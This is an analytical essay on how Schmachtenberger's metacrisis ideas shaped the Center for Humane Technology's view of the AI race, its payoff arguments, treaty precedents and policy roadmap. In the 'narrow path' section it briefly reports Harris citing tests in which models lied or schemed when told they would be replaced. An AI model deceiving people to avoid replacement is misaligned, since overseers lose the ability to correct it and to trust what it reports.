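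The picture is easier to remember than Schmachtenberger's version, but it leaves out the way an attractor draws in a society that does nothing. A gutter doesn't pull on the ball, so a good bowler only has to aim straight. The text beside the picture partly makes up for this by explaining that centralised control can be a response to decentralised weapons.

The Center's proposals were also more modest than the theory behind them. It suggested banning facial recognition, which would take a tool away from a would-be dictator, and limiting how fast posts can spread, which would slow a mob. Legislators could pass both measures without redesigning civilisation, but they would still have to decide who sets the limit on posts and how to stop that body from silencing its critics.

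The same page lists three examples of "god-like" technology: social media, CRISPR, and GPT-3 together with deepfake videos. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model, in 2020, and the Center listed it more than a year before Harris and Raskin presented *The A.I. Dilemma*, the 2023 talk that made AI the Center's main subject. According to the entry, such software can imitate people faster than anyone can check what is authentic. GPT-3 was an odd example of widely distributed power, since OpenAI ran it on its own servers and could cut off any user. By late 2021, then, the Center had included AI in the metacrisis as a threat to sense-making. The page doesn't mention AI that its makers cannot control, or the race between companies to build more capable models that the Center later described.

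The Center committed itself further in February 2022 with episode 46 of the podcast, *Here's Our Plan And We Don't Know*, in which Lepp questioned Harris and Raskin about their doubts. In the episode notes, the Center adopts Schmachtenberger's generator functions under the name "generator frame" and refers listeners to his episode to learn about them. It credits Forrest Landry with a second idea, that people damage different things by the same four steps. Loggers turn a tree into a quantity of lumber, cut it down, use up the forest and pollute what is left. Platforms turn attention into clicks, extract it with algorithms, deplete people's well-being and pollute public discussion.

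The episode also promoted Doubt Club, a monthly meeting where start-up founders confess their doubts about their product, their company and their life's mission. That is a healthy habit, but the notes don't apply it to the generator frame. They tell listeners that anyone who cares about the problems of exponential technology must care about these causes, and that was the claim that most needed questioning.

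### A goal without a mechanism

On Schmachtenberger's third path, an educated public keeps dangerous powers in check without a dictator, using technology that improves its judgement. Life, who admires him, describes this future as a participatory civilisation that grows stronger under stress and spreads wisdom instead of concentrating it. But he adds that "naming the basin is not the same as living there". The description leaves out what to do first and why competitors who gain from the present system would go along.

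The Civilization Research Institute's own work makes the gap harder to close. The institute says there is no historical precedent for a strategy that could prevent the coming catastrophes, and it counts the best practices of education, law and politics among the main causes of the metacrisis. But an educated public would presumably have to come from some kind of schools, laws and elections.

Schmachtenberger does have the beginnings of an answer. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2021 that "social technologies" must guide physical ones. In August 2022 he gave the media company Rebel Wisdom two interviews totaling four and a half hours, according to The Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022). The chapter headings in Rebel Wisdom's *In Search of the Third Attractor* include "benevolent dictatorship doesn't work", education, and "infrastructure, social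 structure, superstructure". The last three terms come from the anthropologist Marvin Harris, who argued that the ways people produce what they need largely shape their institutions, and through them their beliefs.

Together, these ideas suggest a loop in which better-designed feeds help citizens understand public problems, those citizens elect governments able to regulate technology, and the governments require companies to improve the feeds again. Douyin is evidence that an app can steer children towards science, but not that a company would do this without an order from the state. Somebody therefore still has to start the loop, perhaps Apple or an already divided legislature.

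Schmachtenberger gave ZDoggMD an example of a society that had solved such a problem, based on a conversation with the biologist Bret Weinstein. Under strict lifelong monogamy, a man who wanted sex first had to convince a woman's parents, her preacher and the neighbours that he would make a good husband, so selfish men had a reason to behave. Schmachtenberger accepted that communities enforced the system by shaming women, which he called terrible in a modern context. He asked how people could have more freedom than it allowed without rewarding bad behaviour, but he didn't answer the question, and the one working mechanism in his example was a small version of the oppression he wants to avoid.

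Education also has limits. With the invented numbers, if a million people could destroy civilisation, schools would have to make each of them about 110 times less likely to try just to match the risk from nine states. It would be easier to ensure that far fewer people have the means. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders and customers for signs of danger without monitoring the general public. Governments can require such checks while rivalry continues and before anyone knows how to build a third attractor.

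## How much of the Center's view of the AI race comes from Schmachtenberger?

Harris says phone calls in January 2023 led the Center to take up AI. People inside the leading AI labs told him and Raskin that a huge leap was coming, meaning GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. They said the "arms race dynamic" between the labs was out of control and asked the two men to use their connections to warn Washington. In an interview recorded in March 2026 for The Great Simplification, Harris said he "wasn't really tracking AI" and remembered asking why the people who had worked on AI safety for years didn't already have this handled.

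That slightly understates their earlier involvement with AI. Harris had called Facebook's feed a runaway AI in 2018, the Center had listed GPT-3 among its godlike technologies in 2021, and Raskin had been using AI to study animal communication since 2017. But none of this had led the Center to describe a race between AI labs. Harris says he heard about that race from people taking part in it.

### The three rules

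Harris and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people and turned what they learned into *The A.I. Dilemma*, a talk they gave in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The Center for Humane Technology's *Press & Media* dates the video to 5 April 2023.

They began with three rules. The first is that anyone who invents a technology uncovers a new class of responsibility. Nobody needed a right to be forgotten until computers could store information about people forever, and American lawyers had to invent a right to privacy once mass-produced cameras went on sale. The second is that a technology that confers power will start a race. The third is that if the competitors do not coordinate, "the race will end in tragedy". They added that no single player can stop it.

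This is close to a multipolar trap in plain words, but Harris and Raskin said it was what their earlier work in *The Social Dilemma* had been about. They called social media humanity's first contact with AI and language models the second, and said companies that had competed for attention would now compete for intimacy. Snapchat had just put a chatbot at the top of users' friend lists, so one of the speakers posed as a 13-year-old girl planning a trip with a man 18 years older. The chatbot said it sounded like fun and suggested candles. The test showed that Snapchat had released something unsafe for children, but it didn't show that competition had forced the company to release it.

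The second rule is too strong. Harris and Raskin pointed out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and several other countries could build a bomb if they wanted to. As evidence for the tragedy, the speakers cited a 2022 survey in which, they said, half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from uncontrolled AI at 10% or more. Only 162 people answered that question.

Schmachtenberger's influence is noticeable in places. The speakers warned that anyone who tackled addiction and disinformation separately would be playing whack-a-mole and would never reach the "generator function". They also cited the United Nations and Bretton Woods as examples of what people built after the atomic bomb, as he had in 2021. They did not credit him with either point, but the three rules do not depend on them.

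### The narrow path

Schmachtenberger's influence is much plainer in *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, the TED talk Harris gave in April 2025. Harris (2025) drew two axes. On one, "let it rip", AI's power spreads to every business, laboratory and 16-year-old, which leads to deepfakes, hacking and home-made biological weapons. He called this chaos an "endgame attractor". On the other, "lock it down", the power stays with a few companies or governments, which leads to dystopia. Harris proposed a narrow path between them, on which power is "matched with responsibility at every level".

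This is the Center's 2021 bowling lane redrawn as a graph. The word "attractor" does not appear in *The Narrow Path* (2025), the edited text of the talk. Harris thanks six people by name in that text, "and others". The six include Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who has given her own TED talk about destructive competition in AI, but not Schmachtenberger.

Harris gave Schmachtenberger the missing credit a year later on the podcast Modern Wisdom, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). The host, Chris Williamson, asked whether he would accept a totalitarian world if the alternative was the destruction of humanity. Harris recognised the question as Bostrom's, then called for "a third attractor, to quote Daniel Schmachtenberger", and said the narrow path was another name for it. He had also told The Great Simplification that an unattributed line near the end of the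 TED talk, that every tradition's idea of wisdom involves restraint, was "quoting Daniel". He gave no surname there, but he had quoted Schmachtenberger by his full name two minutes earlier.

One part of the talk, the risk that nobody can control AI, came from AI safety researchers and doesn't fit Schmachtenberger's scheme. Chaos and dystopia are both about which people hold the power, whereas an AI that escapes control is a disaster whoever built it. Harris said the choice between the two axes assumes that somebody can control AI, and he cited tests in which models lied or schemed when told they would be replaced. He said he used to be very sceptical when friends in the AI community warned him of this. In 2023 he and Raskin had set such scenarios aside.

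### What Harris borrowed and what he already had

The ideas Harris most clearly took from Schmachtenberger are the third attractor, the line about restraint and the maxim that the power of gods requires the wisdom of gods. He also says Schmachtenberger introduced him to the work of the anthropologist Marvin Harris, which he uses to argue that a society with no economic need for people may stop valuing them.

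Harris came close to giving Schmachtenberger more credit in the March 2026 interview. He said he was "channeling" Schmachtenberger when he quoted the inventor Charles Kettering's line that a problem well stated is half solved, and then immediately described the AI race and the shortcuts it encourages. But he was crediting Schmachtenberger with the method of finding a problem's cause before proposing a cure, not with that account of the race.

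Harris's idea of a race predates his conversations with Schmachtenberger. He says he understood the competition for attention in 2013, after a hike in Santa Cruz, about three years before those conversations began. The lab employees told him that AI companies were competing in the same way. He explains the logic of the race with the prisoner's dilemma, which is in any textbook on game theory, and he could also have learned that logic from Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch. Harris agreed when Williamson called Alexander the best blogger on the planet.

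Other parts of the Center's view come from people other than Schmachtenberger. Harris often cites E. O. Wilson for the contrast between ancient brains and godlike technology. His economic warning comes from Luke Drago's "intelligence curse", the idea that governments living off AI revenue would neglect their people, as some oil states do.

Schmachtenberger contributed little to Harris's account of the race itself, but much of what Harris builds around it. Without him, Harris would still have argued that competition makes companies reckless. Harris would probably have said less about the danger of putting one authority in charge, although he could have learned that from Bostrom too.

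### Does a cautious company have to lose?

Harris told Williamson that Anthropic wants to be the safe AI company, but that it will lose users, investors and influence on policy if its models are weaker and come out more slowly than its rivals'. In the same interview, he said that nobody wins by being first to build an AI that nobody can control. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he offered a way to reconcile these claims, saying that the race changes once people are more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to a rival.

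The first claim fits both of the earlier payoff examples, in which a side that holds back against an aggressive rival gets 0, when it could have got 1 by being aggressive too. The second claim fits only the example in which the harm also reaches a lone aggressor, who then gets 2 instead of 4. In both examples, each side gets 3 if both hold back. An executive who expects to control the technology will expect to get 4 as the lone aggressor.

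A real company can't be sure which situation it is in. Suppose it thinks there is a chance *q* that a lone winner would be harmed too, and a chance *p* that its rival will hold back. If the two are independent, holding back is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth *p*(4 − 2*q*) + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* × *q* is more than one half. A company that is 70% sure a lone winner would be harmed and 70% sure its rival will hold back should therefore still race, because 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49.

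Harris's usual remedy is common knowledge, which he hopes to spread through the documentary *The AI Doc*. This can raise *q*, and if each side knows that the other is frightened, *p* as well. But by the same sum, if executives think they would probably keep control of what they win, even complete trust in their rivals will not stop them, and only a penalty will. Harris told the TED audience that if everyone sees the present path as insane, the rational choice is to coordinate, but this is true only if the path is insane for the winner too.

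His history of the industry suggests that distrust started the race. He told The Great Simplification that it is not necessarily true that "someone else will" build AI, since DeepMind had no credible rival in about 2011. Elon Musk then became alarmed that Google's Larry Page did not care whether humans survived, and helped to start OpenAI. According to Harris, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis told Musk that this would set off a race. Later, OpenAI employees who doubted its safety left to found Anthropic. More trust might have prevented the race, but if one lab stopped today, the others would continue.

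Harris says OpenAI treats that as a reason to keep going. In his published TED text, he complained that it had openly refused to withhold dangerous capabilities unless other labs showed restraint. This policy is sensible if winning alone would harm the winner too, because each company then does best by doing what its rival does. But no lab will stop if each waits for another to stop first.

Anthropic did act alone when it refused the Pentagon unlimited military use of its technology. TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen* recounts how the Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", while OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, as we would expect from the trap. But Harris says that subscriptions to ChatGPT then fell and Anthropic's rose, so the public may have made up for some of the harm to Anthropic.

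In July 2026, AI company employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Harris seems to mean the same appeal in *Former Google employee & nonprofit co-founder adds to growing calls to slow down AI* (2026), where he cites 1,300 lab employees as saying "we need to slow down frontier development". The request Nolan describes is more cautious, since asking for the means to slow down doesn't commit anyone to using them.

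### The precedents, and the problem of checking

When people call the AI race inevitable, Harris gives examples of countries that stopped a race. His favourites are the nuclear test ban and the Montreal Protocol, the agreement on CFCs. In his telling, governments acted after the danger became clear.

Clarity played a part in the 1963 test ban and the Montreal Protocol, but both are better evidence for the importance of checking and penalties than for that of common knowledge. The test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water. Negotiators left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, because they couldn't agree on inspections, and the superpowers went on testing underground for decades. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it.

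Harris's main example of common knowledge is *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war. He says it was later shown in the Soviet Union, so each side knew the other had seen it, and that this contributed to Reagan and Gorbachev's talks in Reykjavik. But those talks took place in October 1986, before both dates he has given for the Soviet broadcast. He and Raskin dated it to 1987 in *The A.I. Dilemma*, and he put it in 1989 in the March 2026 interview. The film may well have influenced Reagan. The treaty that he and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 relied on each side's inspectors visiting the other's missile sites.

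Harris also says that India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty during a shooting war. They signed it in 1960, five years before the war he seems to mean. A more accurate account would still support his argument, because the treaty survived several wars, though India suspended it in 2025.

On Modern Wisdom, Williamson asked how anyone would know if a country signed a moratorium and then carried on in secret. Harris called this the hardest coordination problem humanity has faced. He recalled that in the 1960s Robert Oppenheimer thought it was too late to control nuclear weapons, but others later developed much of the monitoring system of satellites, seismic sensors and inspectors. For AI, he suggested monitoring data centres and using chips that report where they are. This could work while the strongest models need enormous numbers of chips from a few suppliers. Williamson objected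 that developers keep finding ways to do more with less, so a machine the size of a room might one day be enough. Harris conceded that the situation "may shift".

If it does, the choice between chaos and dystopia returns, because inspectors would have to search ordinary buildings instead of a few giant ones. That is a reason to agree on limits early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications.

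### The case for racing

Some critics reject the premise. According to Fortune (2025), the accelerationists around President Trump's adviser David Sacks think that excessive caution and regulation do more harm than good. If they are right, AI development isn't a trap, because competitors are better off if they all race than if they all hold back.

Harris replies that the benefits and dangers are not symmetrical, because a cure for cancer would not stop an AI from going rogue, but a rogue AI could wipe out the benefit of the cure. This is a strong argument against risking extinction, but it leaves out the dangers that AI might reduce. Faster vaccine development could stop a pandemic, for example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that freezing technology leaves people exposed to the risks they already face.

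Other critics accept that there is a race and want America to win it. Dawn (2026) reports that figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the Future of Life Institute, another group campaigning on AI, of ceding ground to China. The same charge would apply to the Center. Harris usually answers that America beat China to social media and became weaker for it, so the race that matters is to govern the technology better. The comparison works for chatbots that harm their own country's children, but less well for AI that finds weaknesses in another country's defences, because coming second in that race may be dangerous however well a country governs itself.

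Harris's other answer has changed. In 2023 he and Raskin wanted companies to slow the public release of their models while research continued. They said this would do America little harm, because China's government distrusted models it couldn't control and its developers relied on copying American ones. By 2025 Harris was praising the Chinese company DeepSeek's achievements, and he now wants limits that bind both the United States and China. He still argues that Chinese firms copy American models within days, which would make a lead worth less than the racers suppose.

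The US government has refused to consider them. According to Common Dreams, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and warned against "centralized control". He was, in effect, worried about Harris's second axis. Harris replies by asking whether anyone would call the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, totalitarian.

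### What the Center asks for

The Center for Humane Technology presented its programme, *The AI Roadmap*, on its podcast on 2 April 2026. *The AI Roadmap* has seven principles and repeats the narrow path's formula about power and responsibility. The sixth principle calls for international limits and attributes the race to an "if we don't build it, someone else will" way of thinking. The seventh is that no small group should hold most of the power. The other five, on safety, legal responsibility, human well-being, work and rights, don't depend on a theory of the metacrisis.

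The Center's requests to American lawmakers are even more conventional. In its *AI Legislative Guide*, it asks for compulsory testing before release, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and laws that treat AI as a product, so that companies are liable for the harm it does. It wants binding rules because, it says, companies have abandoned their own safety commitments as competition has grown. Like the fine in the payoff example, liability makes recklessness expensive but leaves the companies as competitive as ever. Schmachtenberger told Jim Rutt that reforms of this kind could not succeed. The Center has adopted his diagnosis but not his pessimism about ordinary law. It has also defended the right of states to pass such laws, and it protested when Trump moved against them, as The Decoder reported in *CHT blasts Trump's executive order for creating an AI accountability vacuum*.

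The Center has also backed a more drastic measure. Its logo appears among the signatories' logos on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which, according to TechCrunch, calls for a moratorium on superintelligence until scientists have shown it to be safe. Harris was warier when Williamson asked him whether he would pause all development. He said he didn't want to sound like "some kind of pause or stop person", then agreed with the AI developers who, he said, would prefer to stop.
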